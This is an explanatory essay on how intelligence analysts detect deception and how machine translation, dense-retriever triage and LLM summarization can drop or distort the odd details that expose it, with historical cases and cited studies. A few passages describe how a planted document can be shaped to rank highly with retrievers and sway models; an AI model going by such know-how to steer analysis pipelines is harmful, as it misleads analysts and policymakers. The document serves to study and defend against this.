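# Detecting Deception in AI-Assisted Intelligence Analysis

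## Deception, intelligence analysis and where machines now enter it

Intelligence analysts tell governments what foreign states and armed groups are doing and what they will probably do next. Those states and groups often know they are being watched, and some go to great trouble to mislead the analysts. Analysts therefore have methods for judging whether evidence is genuine or has been prepared by an adversary to deceive them. These methods developed when analysts read source reports themselves, either in the original or in a human translation. Machines now do much of that first reading. They translate foreign speech, select the reports that seem important, put them in order and summarize them. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can summarize, translate, answer questions and draft documents, increasingly do this work.

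### Denial and deception

Denial means hiding what is true, and deception means making an opponent believe something false. Japan did both before it attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Its navy practiced denial by changing its radio call signs twice within a month, which made the fleet harder to follow. Its Foreign Office used deception when it announced that a large liner would sail to California on 2 December to bring Japanese citizens home, which suggested that no attack would come while the ship was at sea.

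Egypt's preparations for the war of October 1973 are a common teaching case because Israel saw so much of them and misread their purpose. That year the Egyptian army repeatedly moved forces up to the Suez Canal, called up reservists and sent them home again. Israel responded to one alarm in the spring with a costly alert, and no attack came. When Egyptian forces massed again in the autumn, Egypt described the activity as an exercise, and most of Israeli military intelligence accepted the description. It fitted their belief that Egypt would not go to war before it had the aircraft and missiles to strike deep into Israel. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

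Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig, two American scholars who wrote about military deception in the early 1980s, sorted deceptions by their effect on the target's uncertainty. Some confuse the target by adding plausible possibilities until it delays or spreads its forces too thinly. Others convince the target by making one wrong possibility look so likely that it stops considering the rest. Egypt's exercises worked by convincing, and so did Operation Fortitude, the 1944 Allied plan that led German commanders to expect the main invasion at the Pas de Calais. A confused analyst at least knows that something is wrong and has a reason to keep checking, which a convinced analyst lacks.

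Big deceptions are vulnerable because many people and organizations must keep to the same story. One lapse can expose the whole deception, but only if somebody notices it.

### What an all-source analyst does

*AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst who uses the pen name William Martin, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on a foreign cabinet meeting or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they hand over both their senses and their "sense-making" to an intelligence service. Collectors do the sensing by recruiting agents, taking satellite photographs and intercepting communications. All-source analysts do the sense-making. They compare agents' reports, intercepts, imagery and public material, decide what they mean together, and write an assessment for someone who cannot check it.

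Analysts long did this mostly by experience and argument. A structured analytic technique is a written, step-by-step procedure that makes an analyst's reasoning visible and open to challenge. Some of these techniques date from before 2001, but two failures pushed American agencies to adopt them widely. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11 found that agencies had information about parts of the plot but had not put it together, and it blamed failures of imagination as well as organization. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. In 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee concluded that analysts had presumed the weapons existed and had interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit that presumption. That December, Congress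 passed a reform law that called for alternative analysis, and official analytic standards followed. Agencies adopted the techniques much faster than anyone tested them, and the evidence that they improve accuracy is still mixed.

The Iraq estimate suggests that making analysts more suspicious is not enough. Analysts were already suspicious because Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, so they took the lack of evidence as a sign of better hiding. A method for detecting deception has to be able to conclude that there is none.

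Four methods matter most here:

- Searching for incongruities means looking for details that conflict with the rest of the picture, or with the adversary's usual behaviour, and asking whether a deception would explain them.
- A deception checklist is a set of questions about the adversary's motive, past practice, control of sources and the evidence itself, which the analyst answers to decide whether deception is likely.
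- Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) scores each item of evidence against several explanations and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.
- A key assumptions check lists what a judgment takes for granted and tests each item.

All of them work on fairly raw material. The analyst needs the odd remark in its original wording, the source's name or number, the date the information arrived, and the route it took.

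### The processing chain

American agencies have relied on the intelligence cycle for more than 80 years. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) lists its stages as collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. The processing chain is the series of machine steps between a source and the analyst, so it covers the early part of the cycle and now some of the analysis.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
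|---|---|---|
| Collection | Radio and telephone traffic, images, agents' accounts, web pages, purchased data | Stored recordings, pictures and text, usually with a time and an origin attached |
| Translation | Foreign speech and writing | Text in the analyst's language, sometimes with the speaker identified |
| Filtering | Everything in the store | The items that match a topic, a name, an object or a pattern |
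| Ranking | The items that passed the filter | A queue, of which the analyst has time for the top |
| Summarization | The top of the queue, or the whole filtered set | A page of prose, with or without links to the items beneath it |

Filtering and ranking make up triage, the machine sorting that determines which reports an analyst sees and in what order. Real systems do not always follow this sequence. Imagery skips translation, and a detector that marks vehicles in a video does the filtering. A chatbot connected to a database can combine the last three steps by retrieving passages that match a question, ordering them and drafting an answer.

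Suppose a service intercepts 200,000 telephone calls in a week from one military district. Software transcribes and translates them, and a filter keeps the 5,000 that mention units, fuel or movement. A ranking model selects 150 of those to show the team, and an LLM condenses the 150 into a page. The analyst reads the page and opens ten of the calls, or one in every 20,000 intercepted.

Now suppose that the district is faking a build-up, and that in one call a sergeant grumbles that his battalion has orders to leave its ammunition behind. An analyst would want to find this lapse. The transcription has to capture the words, the translation has to keep the "behind", the filter has to match a call about ammunition, the ranking has to place the call in the top 150, and the summary has to include a remark that no other call repeats. If any step fails, the analyst will miss the remark unless they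 happen to go back and open that call.

No analyst ever read all 200,000 calls. Human linguists and clerks used to choose which ones the analyst read, and they missed things too, so the fair comparison is between the machine's sorting and theirs.

### What the agencies use in 2026

Most public knowledge of current systems comes from officials' speeches and from people close to the agencies. The fullest statement is a speech that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave on 9 April 2026 at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. Ellis said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and would put AI "coworkers" into its analysis software. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but will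 help to draft key judgments, edit them and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. It will also help with triage and flag trends. Ellis planned to add the coworkers to all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

Of these uses, triage probably matters most for deception, because analysts cannot object to the exclusion of a report they do not know about, whereas they can read a clumsy draft and reject it.

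Ellis also said that the CIA had, for the first time, used AI to generate an intelligence report. Accounts differ on how much the machine did. Defense One reports only that the agency used AI to generate it, while Semafor says the report was written "without human involvement". OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies* reproduces the opening of Politico's story, which uses the word "autonomous". The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* draws on Politico's account but uses "fully autonomous". In SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the host of the event uses the much weaker "AI-assisted". None of these accounts presents the stronger wording as a direct quotation from Ellis. The safe reading is that a model produced the text and that the extent of human checking is unknown.

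The date is also unclear. Defense One can be read as meaning 2025, while Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), a longer version of the same story, says "recently". It is also unclear what sort of report this was. Only Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026) connects it with the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs agents. If that is right, the machine may have written up information from a source for circulation rather than composed a finished assessment. Writing up is the stage at which someone has to record how the source knows what he claims to know. But the piece is an enthusiastic blog post by a technologist, and no other account repeats the detail. None of the accounts gives the report's subject or sources, or says whether it turned out to be correct.

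Other tools cover the rest of the chain. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, describes three of them:

- The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses LLMs to summarize large volumes of open-source material, and analysts can question it through a chatbot.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, has software that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts can triage millions of intercepts and concentrate on a small fraction.
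- At the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, software increasingly does the examination of video that once took people many hours.

According to the same piece, some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. Neither the piece nor the accounts of Ellis's speech give error rates. There is enough evidence that the tools exist, but how often they omit or distort something important is not public.

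The CIA's leadership does not plan to wait for such figures. The agency reorganized its technology offices in mid-2026 (SC Media, *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing*, 2026), and its director, John Ratcliffe, argued that a "risk-free approach" to new technology does not exist (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, 2026).

### Two incidents

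The little evidence available from outside the official statements comes from journalists. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military during the spring's war with Iran. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays the sequence of events. An analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air before officials examined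 the report more closely and found out how the analyst had made it.

The account relies on four anonymous sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, and the Pentagon have not commented. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The distinction may matter less than it seems, since a former official dismissed the internal tools as "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to CNN reporting repeated in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

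Nobody has suggested that China or Iran planted anything, so this was an error, not a deception. But the standard format made a chatbot's guess look as if it had gone through the usual checks, and it would have done the same for a false manifest written by an adversary to deceive analysts.

The second incident became public in November 2026, when news organizations reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified system that US analysts use to study open-source material. Tehran Times' *CIA and two other spy agencies hacked, unclassified data exposed*, an Iranian paper's account of a New York Times story, lists the CIA, the NGA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as affected. Investigators do not know who did it, and officials said that classified systems were untouched. The loss most relevant to deception would be the record of what analysts had looked up. Security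 specialists quoted in International Business Times UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* warned that such access could reveal priorities and blind spots. A deceiver who knew these could probably tell where to plant false material for the machines to pick up. No public evidence shows that anyone has used the breach in this way.

### The open question

Grunspan and colleagues expect intelligence officers to move from processing data by hand to overseeing AI systems and verifying their output. An officer can check a summary against the reports it cites, but that check will not reveal the sergeant's complaint if the filter dropped it, or expose a planted document that the summary reproduces faithfully. Justin Edmondson, an analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms reward speed and legibility, and that the resulting pressure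 on judgment rarely shows up as an immediate error. An agency could therefore lose some of its ability to detect deception well before anyone noticed. This raises the question of whether methods built for people reading sources still work for people reading machine output.

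## How analysts detect deception from things that do not fit

Analysts look for incongruities because a deceiver has to hide a real plan while faking another, and seldom does both perfectly. An army that wants to fake an attack in the north while it prepares one in the south must suppress the traces of its real preparations, such as radio traffic, fuel deliveries, cancelled leave and gossip, and manufacture similar traces in the north. Details clash when part of the real plan shows through or the false one lacks something that a real one would have.

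R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence for Britain's Air Ministry in the Second World War, got this idea partly from practical jokes, which he thought worked by creating an incongruity. Michael Bennett and Edward Waltz credit Jones with the method in their 2007 book on counterdeception, according to *Cyber Counterdeception*, a book chapter from the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the American government. Barton Whaley, an American historian of deception, and Jeffrey Busby, a magician, later developed what they called congruity theory. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004), also from MITRE, treats the theory as a remedy for the first mistake analysts make, missing the odd detail or dismissing it too soon.

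Jones and Whaley both believed that the analyst has the advantage, since a deceiver must get everything right and the analyst needs to catch only one slip, though others disagree. Whaley's own figures support only part of this claim. His *Stratagem* examined 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968, and in every case security was imperfect and some warning reached the victim. Yet deception succeeded in 91% of the cases in which someone tried it, as Heuer reports in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981). The true rate may be lower, because historians probably write more about deceptions that worked. Still, the victims seem to have had clues and mostly failed to use them.

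### From an odd detail to a test

Take the sergeant who grumbles on the telephone that his battalion has orders to leave its ammunition behind. An analyst who hears him can proceed in four steps:

1. Hold a baseline. The analyst knows how this army normally moves, and that its battalions carry ammunition when they expect to fight.
2. Notice a departure. This battalion is moving towards the border without any.
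3. Ask what else would be true if the departure were deliberate. If the build-up is a show, the ammunition depots should stay full and the field hospitals should stay in barracks.
4. Look for those things through another channel, such as satellite images of the depots or an agent who works on the railway.

In the third step, the analyst uses an oddity to make a prediction that could prove wrong. The ammunition may be following by train, or the sergeant may have misunderstood his orders. If so, the depots will empty, and the analyst can drop the suspicion of deception.

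The fourth step matters because a single channel can mislead for innocent reasons. Stech and Elsässer give the example of a satellite image that shows nothing. Fog may have covered the site, or the adversary may have hidden it with smoke, and analysts cannot tell which from one image. Nor can they tell from one report whether an agent invented a story to earn more money or works for the other side. The difference appears only across many events and several kinds of collection, because coordinated deception repeatedly skews the evidence in the same direction, while fog and greed produce scattered errors.

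According to Stech and Elsässer's summary, Jones also advised looking at an anomaly both more closely and from further back, and comparing the spread of the data as well as the average. Suppose a real headquarters sends an average of 100 radio messages a day, but anywhere from 40 on a quiet Sunday to 180 in a crisis. A team of radio operators faking that headquarters may match the average but send between 95 and 105 messages every day, which is suspiciously regular.

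He also recommended experiments that force the enemy to reveal something. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Americans suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages stood for Midway Island, so they had the garrison radio in plain language that it was short of fresh water. Japanese listeners soon reported that AF was short of water. The Americans were confirming a target rather than exposing a deception, but the reasoning is the same. The Japanese passed the message on as fact despite an incongruity, which was that a garrison expecting an attack does not usually broadcast a weakness where the enemy can hear it.

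### Why people explain the clues away

Richards Heuer, who had worked at the CIA for nearly three decades, used experimental psychology in his 1981 paper to explain why analysts fail to use such clues. The more ambiguous the evidence, the more people see in it what they already expect. Intelligence is usually ambiguous and arrives in small pieces. No single piece is strong enough to overturn the analyst's view, so the analyst finds a minor explanation for each one and fits it into that view. An American review of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war found that analysts had compared each day's reports with the previous day's but had never examined the accumulated evidence as a whole.

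This is why Heuer thought it much easier to reinforce a belief than to change one. In Whaley's collection, 79% of the cases exploited something the victim already believed. In Heuer's most extreme example, British intelligence tried to discredit one of the German agents it had turned, so that its other double agents would look more trustworthy. The Germans went on believing that the man was loyal to them, however blatantly he behaved.

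The Japanese navy showed the same habit before Midway, and also had some bad luck. In late May its listeners noticed that American air patrols from the island now reached 700 miles instead of 500, and that the share of urgent messages in Hawaiian waters had risen sharply. The naval staff concluded on 2 June that the Americans had probably discovered the plan and might be sending carriers, but the Japanese carrier force never received that warning. On 3 June it estimated that no powerful American force was nearby. The next day American dive bombers sank three of its carriers within minutes and a fourth later. Stech and Elsässer assembled these clues sixty years later, with a knowledge of which ones mattered that the officers at the time lacked.

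Exposing a false source does not fully undo the damage. In an experiment Heuer describes, psychologists asked people to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones. They told some participants they had done well and others they had done badly, then admitted that the scores had nothing to do with performance. The participants still believed they were good or bad at the task. Heuer suggests that people build a causal story around a piece of evidence, and the story still seems plausible after the evidence is discredited. An officer who learns that his source was a double agent may therefore keep the impressions the source gave him, telling himself that the information was true anyway or that the warning about the source was wrong.

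Missing evidence poses a different problem because it can be overlooked. Researchers showed one group a full diagram of the ways a complex system could fail, and another group the same diagram with branches removed. The second group did not notice how much was missing. This matters especially for denial, because an adversary who hides something well may leave no conflicting details. The analyst then has to work out what evidence a real plan would have produced, judge whether collection could have picked it up, and, if so, ask why it did not.

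### Whether experts do better

Cynthia Grabo, who wrote a classic book on warning of surprise attack, cautioned that the most expert analysts may sometimes be as vulnerable to deception as novices (quoted in Bruce, 2020).

Auditors face a similar problem, since most rarely encounter fraud and the people committing it prepare the accounts. In *Detecting deception*, Johnson and colleagues (2001) asked 24 partners in international accounting firms to review four cases. The partners did not know that all four described real companies that had committed financial fraud. Many failed to detect the manipulation, but a small number succeeded consistently.

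The researchers attribute the successes to a habit learned from ordinary life rather than from auditing. They argue that people who notice an inconsistency and ask what the other side wants, and what it could have done to get it, can recognize a deception they have never met before. They attribute the failures to gaps in accounting knowledge that kept the partners from applying this habit to financial statements. To test the idea, they built a computer model that used the habit, and it detected the frauds. They then added each partner's mistakes to the model, and the altered versions reproduced 84 of the 96 results (24 partners times four cases). That is a good fit, but each version already contained the mistakes of the partner whose results it was meant to reproduce. Predicting the results of a new group of auditors would have been a harder test.

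Other experiments give the explanation some support. In *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors prompted to connect warning signs with management's goals identified more of the relevant fraud risks than auditors without the prompt. The prompt is close to the third step above. According to the Illinois News Bureau, Peecher and Hobson gave veteran auditors a simpler instruction, to listen for signs of negative emotion while chief executives talked about their companies' results, and the auditors' accuracy at spotting fraud rose from 43% to 70%.

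However, every company in the Johnson experiment was a fraud, so a partner who accused every company would have got a perfect score. In practice, honest evidence is far more common than deceptive evidence, and analysts also have to avoid mistaking it for deception.

### Most odd details are innocent

Honest data are full of anomalies. Clerks mistype dates, units change their routines, sources misremember and sensors break. Suppose that a service receives 10,000 reports in a month and that 20 of them belong to a deception. A careful reader, or a program, flags 80% of the deceptive reports as odd and only 5% of the honest ones. All of these numbers are illustrative, and the detection rate is generous. The chance that a flagged report is deceptive is:

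(0.80 × 0.002) ÷ (0.80 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.998) ≈ 0.031

The reader flags 16 deceptive reports and 499 honest ones, so about 3% of the flagged reports are deceptive. Catching all 20 deceptive reports would raise that share only to about 4%. Halving the false alarms would raise it to 6%, and the reader can do that by knowing better what is normal.

People find this sort of reasoning difficult. Stech and Elsässer point out that analysts tend to ask how well evidence fits their explanation and forget to ask how often it would turn up if the explanation were false. Their example is a country where sensors detect krypton gas, which they treat as a by-product of uranium enrichment. (Reprocessing spent nuclear fuel would be a more likely source.) Engineers also use krypton to find pipeline leaks, so in a country with many pipelines the gas is much weaker evidence of enrichment than it seems. Professional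 penetration testers make similar mistakes. Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2026) gave them a server with features that suggested a vulnerability, in a setting where that vulnerability was extremely unlikely, and found that they neglected this low base rate.

False alarms can do as much harm as missed deceptions. Whaley found ten cases in which detailed military plans reached the enemy before an attack. The enemy believed all five fabricated sets and rejected four of the five genuine ones as fabrications. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but tossing a coin would probably have produced more than one correct judgment in ten. In November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was most likely a cover for an attack, but he came to make peace.

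Analysts also find it hard to give up a theory of deception, because almost any evidence can be made to fit it. When the KGB officer Yuri Nosenko defected in 1964, some CIA officers took the inconsistencies in his story as proof that Moscow had sent him, and the agency confined him for more than three years before it accepted him as genuine. Heuer therefore doubted that telling analysts to be more alert to deception would help much. An analyst who distrusts all the evidence falls back on what he already believes and throws out the reports that do not fit. If the deception was designed to confirm his beliefs, those reports are probably the true ones.

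Analysts should treat an anomaly as a reason to collect more information, not as proof of deception. The illustrative figures show how much difference this makes if we assume that a check through a second channel contradicts 75% of the flagged deceptive reports and 5% of the flagged honest ones, and that a third channel does the same.

| Stage | Deceptive reports left | Honest reports left | Share that is deceptive |
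|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |
| Flagged as odd | 16 | 499 | 3% |
| Contradicted by a second channel | 12 | 25 | 32% |
| Contradicted by a third channel | 9 | about 1 | 88% |

A flag is nearly worthless on its own but becomes strong evidence of deception if it passes two further checks. However, those checks miss 7 of the 16 deceptive reports that the first reader caught, and someone has to review 515 flags. A service that cannot review them all has to choose the flags where a deception would matter most.

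### What the analyst needs to see

The table assumes that the channels are independent. If the second channel is really the same agent reporting through an allied service, it adds nothing and the share stays at 3%. Analysts therefore need to know the origin and route of each report. They also need the origins to repair the damage after a service exposes a double agent, because they have to find each judgment that relied on him and make it again without him.

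The analyst also needs to see both sides when reports conflict. If forty reports describe a build-up and one mentions ammunition left behind, the lone report may be a mistake or the only true one. If an editor or a model resolves the conflict in favour of the forty, the analyst can't test the discrepancy. The resulting account will probably also be more convincing because, as Heuer notes, people have more confidence in a small amount of consistent evidence than in a larger body that contains contradictions.

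Summaries have to keep the odd detail and a fair amount of routine material. An analyst who stops reading routine traffic may gradually lose the baseline that keeps false alarms down. Jones's test of the faked headquarters also needs the count for each day, because the monthly average would look normal.

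## What machine filtering and summarization remove

A processing chain has to discard nearly everything, since no analyst can go through 200,000 telephone calls a week. Ranking tends to keep what resembles the analyst's question, and summarization tends to keep what many sources repeat. An incongruity that could expose deception is often a single remark about something nobody thought to ask about, so both steps are likely to lose it.

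### Ranking by resemblance

Many search systems now rank documents with a dense retriever, a model that converts the analyst's query and each document into long lists of numbers and scores each document by how closely its numbers match the query's. A dense retriever can match "tank" with "armoured vehicle", which a plain keyword search would miss. But a document can closely resemble the query and contain nothing new to the analyst. If an analyst searches for signs that a district is preparing to attack, the top results will be calls that sound like preparations for an attack. The sergeant's complaint about leaving ammunition behind will probably rank much lower.

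In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) measured what else raises a document's score. They wrote pairs of documents that differed in one feature and compared their scores over 250 queries for each feature. Documents scored higher if they were short, put the relevant sentence first, used the exact words of the query or repeated the name in the query. In the hardest test, one document answered the question in the middle of unrelated text, while a shorter one repeated the name without answering. Even the best retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. That test was designed to exploit several weaknesses at once, so its results don't show how often retrievers fail in ordinary use.

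Intercepted speech has almost none of the features that retrievers score highly. Callers open with greetings and ramble, and soldiers use nicknames and may mention the revealing detail only once. Retrievers can also miss names that are spelled differently. In one failure that Fayyaz and colleagues examined, a query for Esteban Gomez did not match a document that spelled his first name Estevao. A deceiver who plants a document, by contrast, can choose its length and wording to suit the retriever. Such documents can also harm later steps, since an LLM given the documents the retrievers preferred performed 34% worse than one given no documents.

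Designers often have a language model rewrite the query before the search. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six retrievers and the same four features, for 24 combinations. Without rewriting, 21 of the 24 showed a statistically significant bias. Rewriting cut that to 13 and roughly halved the average strength of the bias, although the preference for short documents stayed fairly strong. Rewriting failed when several biases combined, which is the case a deceiver would try to create. Both studies used openly available retrievers from the early 2020s, and an intelligence agency may have better ones.

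Searching for units without ammunition would help more, since an analyst who does so has a good chance of finding the sergeant's remark. But analysts usually think of that search only after they suspect a show of force, and the remark was supposed to raise that suspicion.

### What duplicate removal hides

Filtering software often removes duplicates so that forty versions of one story do not fill the queue. Suppose an obscure website claims that a brigade has left its barracks, a news agency copies the claim, and a government spokesman later repeats it. If the software keeps only the agency's version, the analyst sees a reputable source and has no sign that the story began somewhere else.

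Copies can also be evidence. If two agents who supposedly do not know each other misspell the same general's name in the same way, one may have copied the other, or a hostile service may have written both reports. If software deletes the second report as a near-duplicate, analysts lose the only sign that the two are connected.

Leaving every copy in the queue causes the opposite problem, because a summary may present one claim as widely confirmed. This is circular reporting, in which several reports look independent but come from one origin. A better design would group the copies and keep each one's time, origin and differences in wording, which analysts also need to count independent sources. These effects follow from how duplicate removal works, but how often they mislead analysts needs to be measured.

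### Summaries that are accurate and incomplete

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit important information. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) collected 245 news stories, each with ten articles, and asked models that are now obsolete to summarize the points on which the articles differed. Human judges found that 96% of GPT-4's sentences were faithful to the sources, but its summaries covered only 37% of the articles' differing answers. GPT-4 worked from extracted sentences because it could not take in ten whole articles at once, but this may not explain the low coverage, since a version of GPT-3.5 that read the articles in full covered only 36%.

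The models generally covered an answer better if many articles contained it. The more faithful models also drew mostly on the first and last articles. An odd detail in the sixth of ten reports would have been less likely to appear in their summaries, both because only one report contained it and because that report was in the middle.

Summaries also change the details they keep. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping a number or other limit on who the finding covers, changing the past tense to the present, and turning the finding into a recommendation. One trial found that two specific weekly doses of a diabetes drug worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young patients,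 but LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

For 100 medical articles, the researchers also compared the models with experts who had summarized the same articles for physicians. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds compared with a plain request. The results varied a lot between models, and summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Setting a model's temperature (the randomness of its output) to zero cut the odds by 76%. The researchers tested the newest of the ten models in March 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

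Some of these changes are harmless in a medical digest, where a reader may reasonably want to know a drug's general effects rather than its results in a particular study. They matter more in intelligence. Suppose a report says that on 3 May two drivers complained that their company had no ammunition, and the summary says that the battalion lacks ammunition. The analyst can no longer tell that the claim rests on two drivers describing one company on one day, and needs those details to check it against satellite images.

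*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined transcripts of Japanese medical videos that software had shortened. Compression tended to remove conversational hedges, the informal expressions that weaken a claim, and any increase in formal expressions of doubt was smaller than the loss. The effect depended on how the researchers designed the input. Soldiers also hedge informally on the telephone, and a summary that drops "I heard that" makes a rumour read like an eyewitness account.

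### Why omissions are hard to detect

An analyst can check a false sentence against its source, but an omission leaves no sentence to check. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, get around this by altering the source instead. They pick a fact, replace it with a plausible alternative and measure how much less probable the existing summary becomes:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

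Here S is the summary, X is the original source and X′ is the altered one. ℓ is the average log-probability that a model assigns to the words of the summary, given one of these sources. In the sergeant's case, a tester would change the transcript so that the battalion takes its ammunition along. If the summary mentions the missing ammunition, it fits the altered transcript badly and Δ is large. Otherwise the change makes little difference and Δ stays near zero.

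The researchers tried this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary contained the chosen fact and the other did not. They averaged over up to three alternatives for each fact. Given one summary of each kind, the method gave the incomplete one the higher omission score 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the best method that looked only at the text was right 64% of the time. But rewording the fact in the source also changed the omission score. When the researchers allowed for this in a simpler version of the test, the figure fell to between 59% and 62%.

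Someone also has to choose the fact in advance, so the method could help an agency test its software with details it already knows about, but it would not find a clue that nobody had noticed. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for hospital records, does not require anyone to choose a fact. It learns from past summaries which sentences clinicians tend to include, then searches the record for similar sentences that are missing from the new summary. An intelligence version would learn from past assessments. If earlier analysts explained away the details that should have alerted them to a deception, as Heuer found analysts often do, the system would learn that those details do not belong in a summary.

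### When the sources disagree

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave older models pairs of web passages that supported opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. The models' answers depended mostly on how relevant a passage was to the question. Adding a line saying that the passage was about the question made the models side with it substantially more often, while adding scientific references had a neutral or negative effect. Someone planting a document could therefore easily make it more persuasive to such models. The researchers did not separately supply each passage's web address or date, so the experiment does not show how the models would have used source information.

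The language of a question can also affect the answer. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) gave models documents in two languages and asked the same questions in each. The answers differed much more between languages when the documents conflicted than when there was only a gap in what they covered. Two analysts asking in different languages could therefore get different answers from the same file without either learning that it contains a conflict. Asking in both languages and comparing the answers might be an easy way to detect such conflicts.

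In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a task closer to an analyst's. They gave GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B sets of documents that disagreed and asked for three-paragraph reports, 100 for each model and set of instructions. About half the claims in the reports were supported by at least one document and contradicted by at least one other. Detailed instructions to hedge, name sources and note conflicts made little difference. The share of these disputed claims fell from 51% to 50% for GPT-5.4-Mini and rose from 54% to 56% for Qwen3.

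These figures probably overstate the problem. If a report says that one source puts the brigade in barracks and another puts it on the road, the scoring can count this as two disputed claims, even though the analyst has learned what he needs to know. Liu and colleagues call the results suggestive, but the results are reason enough to check whether a model told to mention disagreements has done so.

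A system can instead collect the opinions before it writes the summary. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) did this with film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. One model recorded what each critic thought of the plot, the acting and so on. An algorithm then looked for the overall description that differed least from the critics' combined views, and a language model put the result into prose. This gave more consistent results across models than asking each model to reconcile the reviews itself. That simpler method worked reasonably well for GPT-5 but much worse for some smaller models.

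Conflicting reports on whether a battalion has its ammunition cannot both be right, so a compromise between them makes less sense than one between film critics, who can disagree without either being wrong. If the algorithm adds up the disagreements, one call against forty will hardly affect the result. *AutoJourn* (2026) describes a news system whose design is better suited to detecting deception. The system writes one summary of the material that agrees with a position, another of the material that disagrees, and a third that merges them. An analyst could read the second summary on its own, however few reports it drew on. The system is a demonstration, though, and *AutoJourn* notes that no established benchmark exists for this kind of summary.

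### How the losses add up

Suppose that translation preserves 90% of odd details, triage passes 80% of those, and the summary includes half of what remains. These recall figures are illustrative. The chance that a given odd detail reaches the analyst is:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

None of the steps is terrible on its own, but together they leave the analyst seeing only 36% of odd details. Conflicts between reports are even more likely to be missed, because the analyst has to see both details to notice one. If one call mentions ammunition left behind and another report says that the battalion drew its full supply, the chance that the analyst sees both is 0.36 × 0.36, or about 13%.

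The steps are probably not independent, although multiplying like this assumes that a detail which survives translation has the same chance in triage as any other. A mumbled remark in dialect is hard to transcribe, the garbled text then ranks low in triage, and a model is unlikely to include it in a summary. A clear sentence gets through all three steps easily. The table again uses illustrative numbers, this time for an equal mix of clear and awkward details.

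| Type of detail | Recall in translation | Recall in triage | Recall in summary | Reaches the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 74% |
| Awkward | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 11% |
| Equal mix | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 43% |

An agency that tested each step separately on the mix would measure the same 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 as before. Multiplied together, those figures imply that 36% of the details get through the whole chain. The actual share would be higher, but only 11% of the awkward details would get through. Most of a deceiver's lapses are probably among the awkward details, because people slip up in unguarded talk.

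Whether the summary includes one of two conflicting details also depends on whether it includes the other. In the original example, both details reach the summarization step 52% of the time. If the summary always includes both or neither, the analyst sees the conflict 26% of the time. If it always includes only one, the analyst never sees the conflict, even though each detail still has a 36% chance of reaching the analyst.

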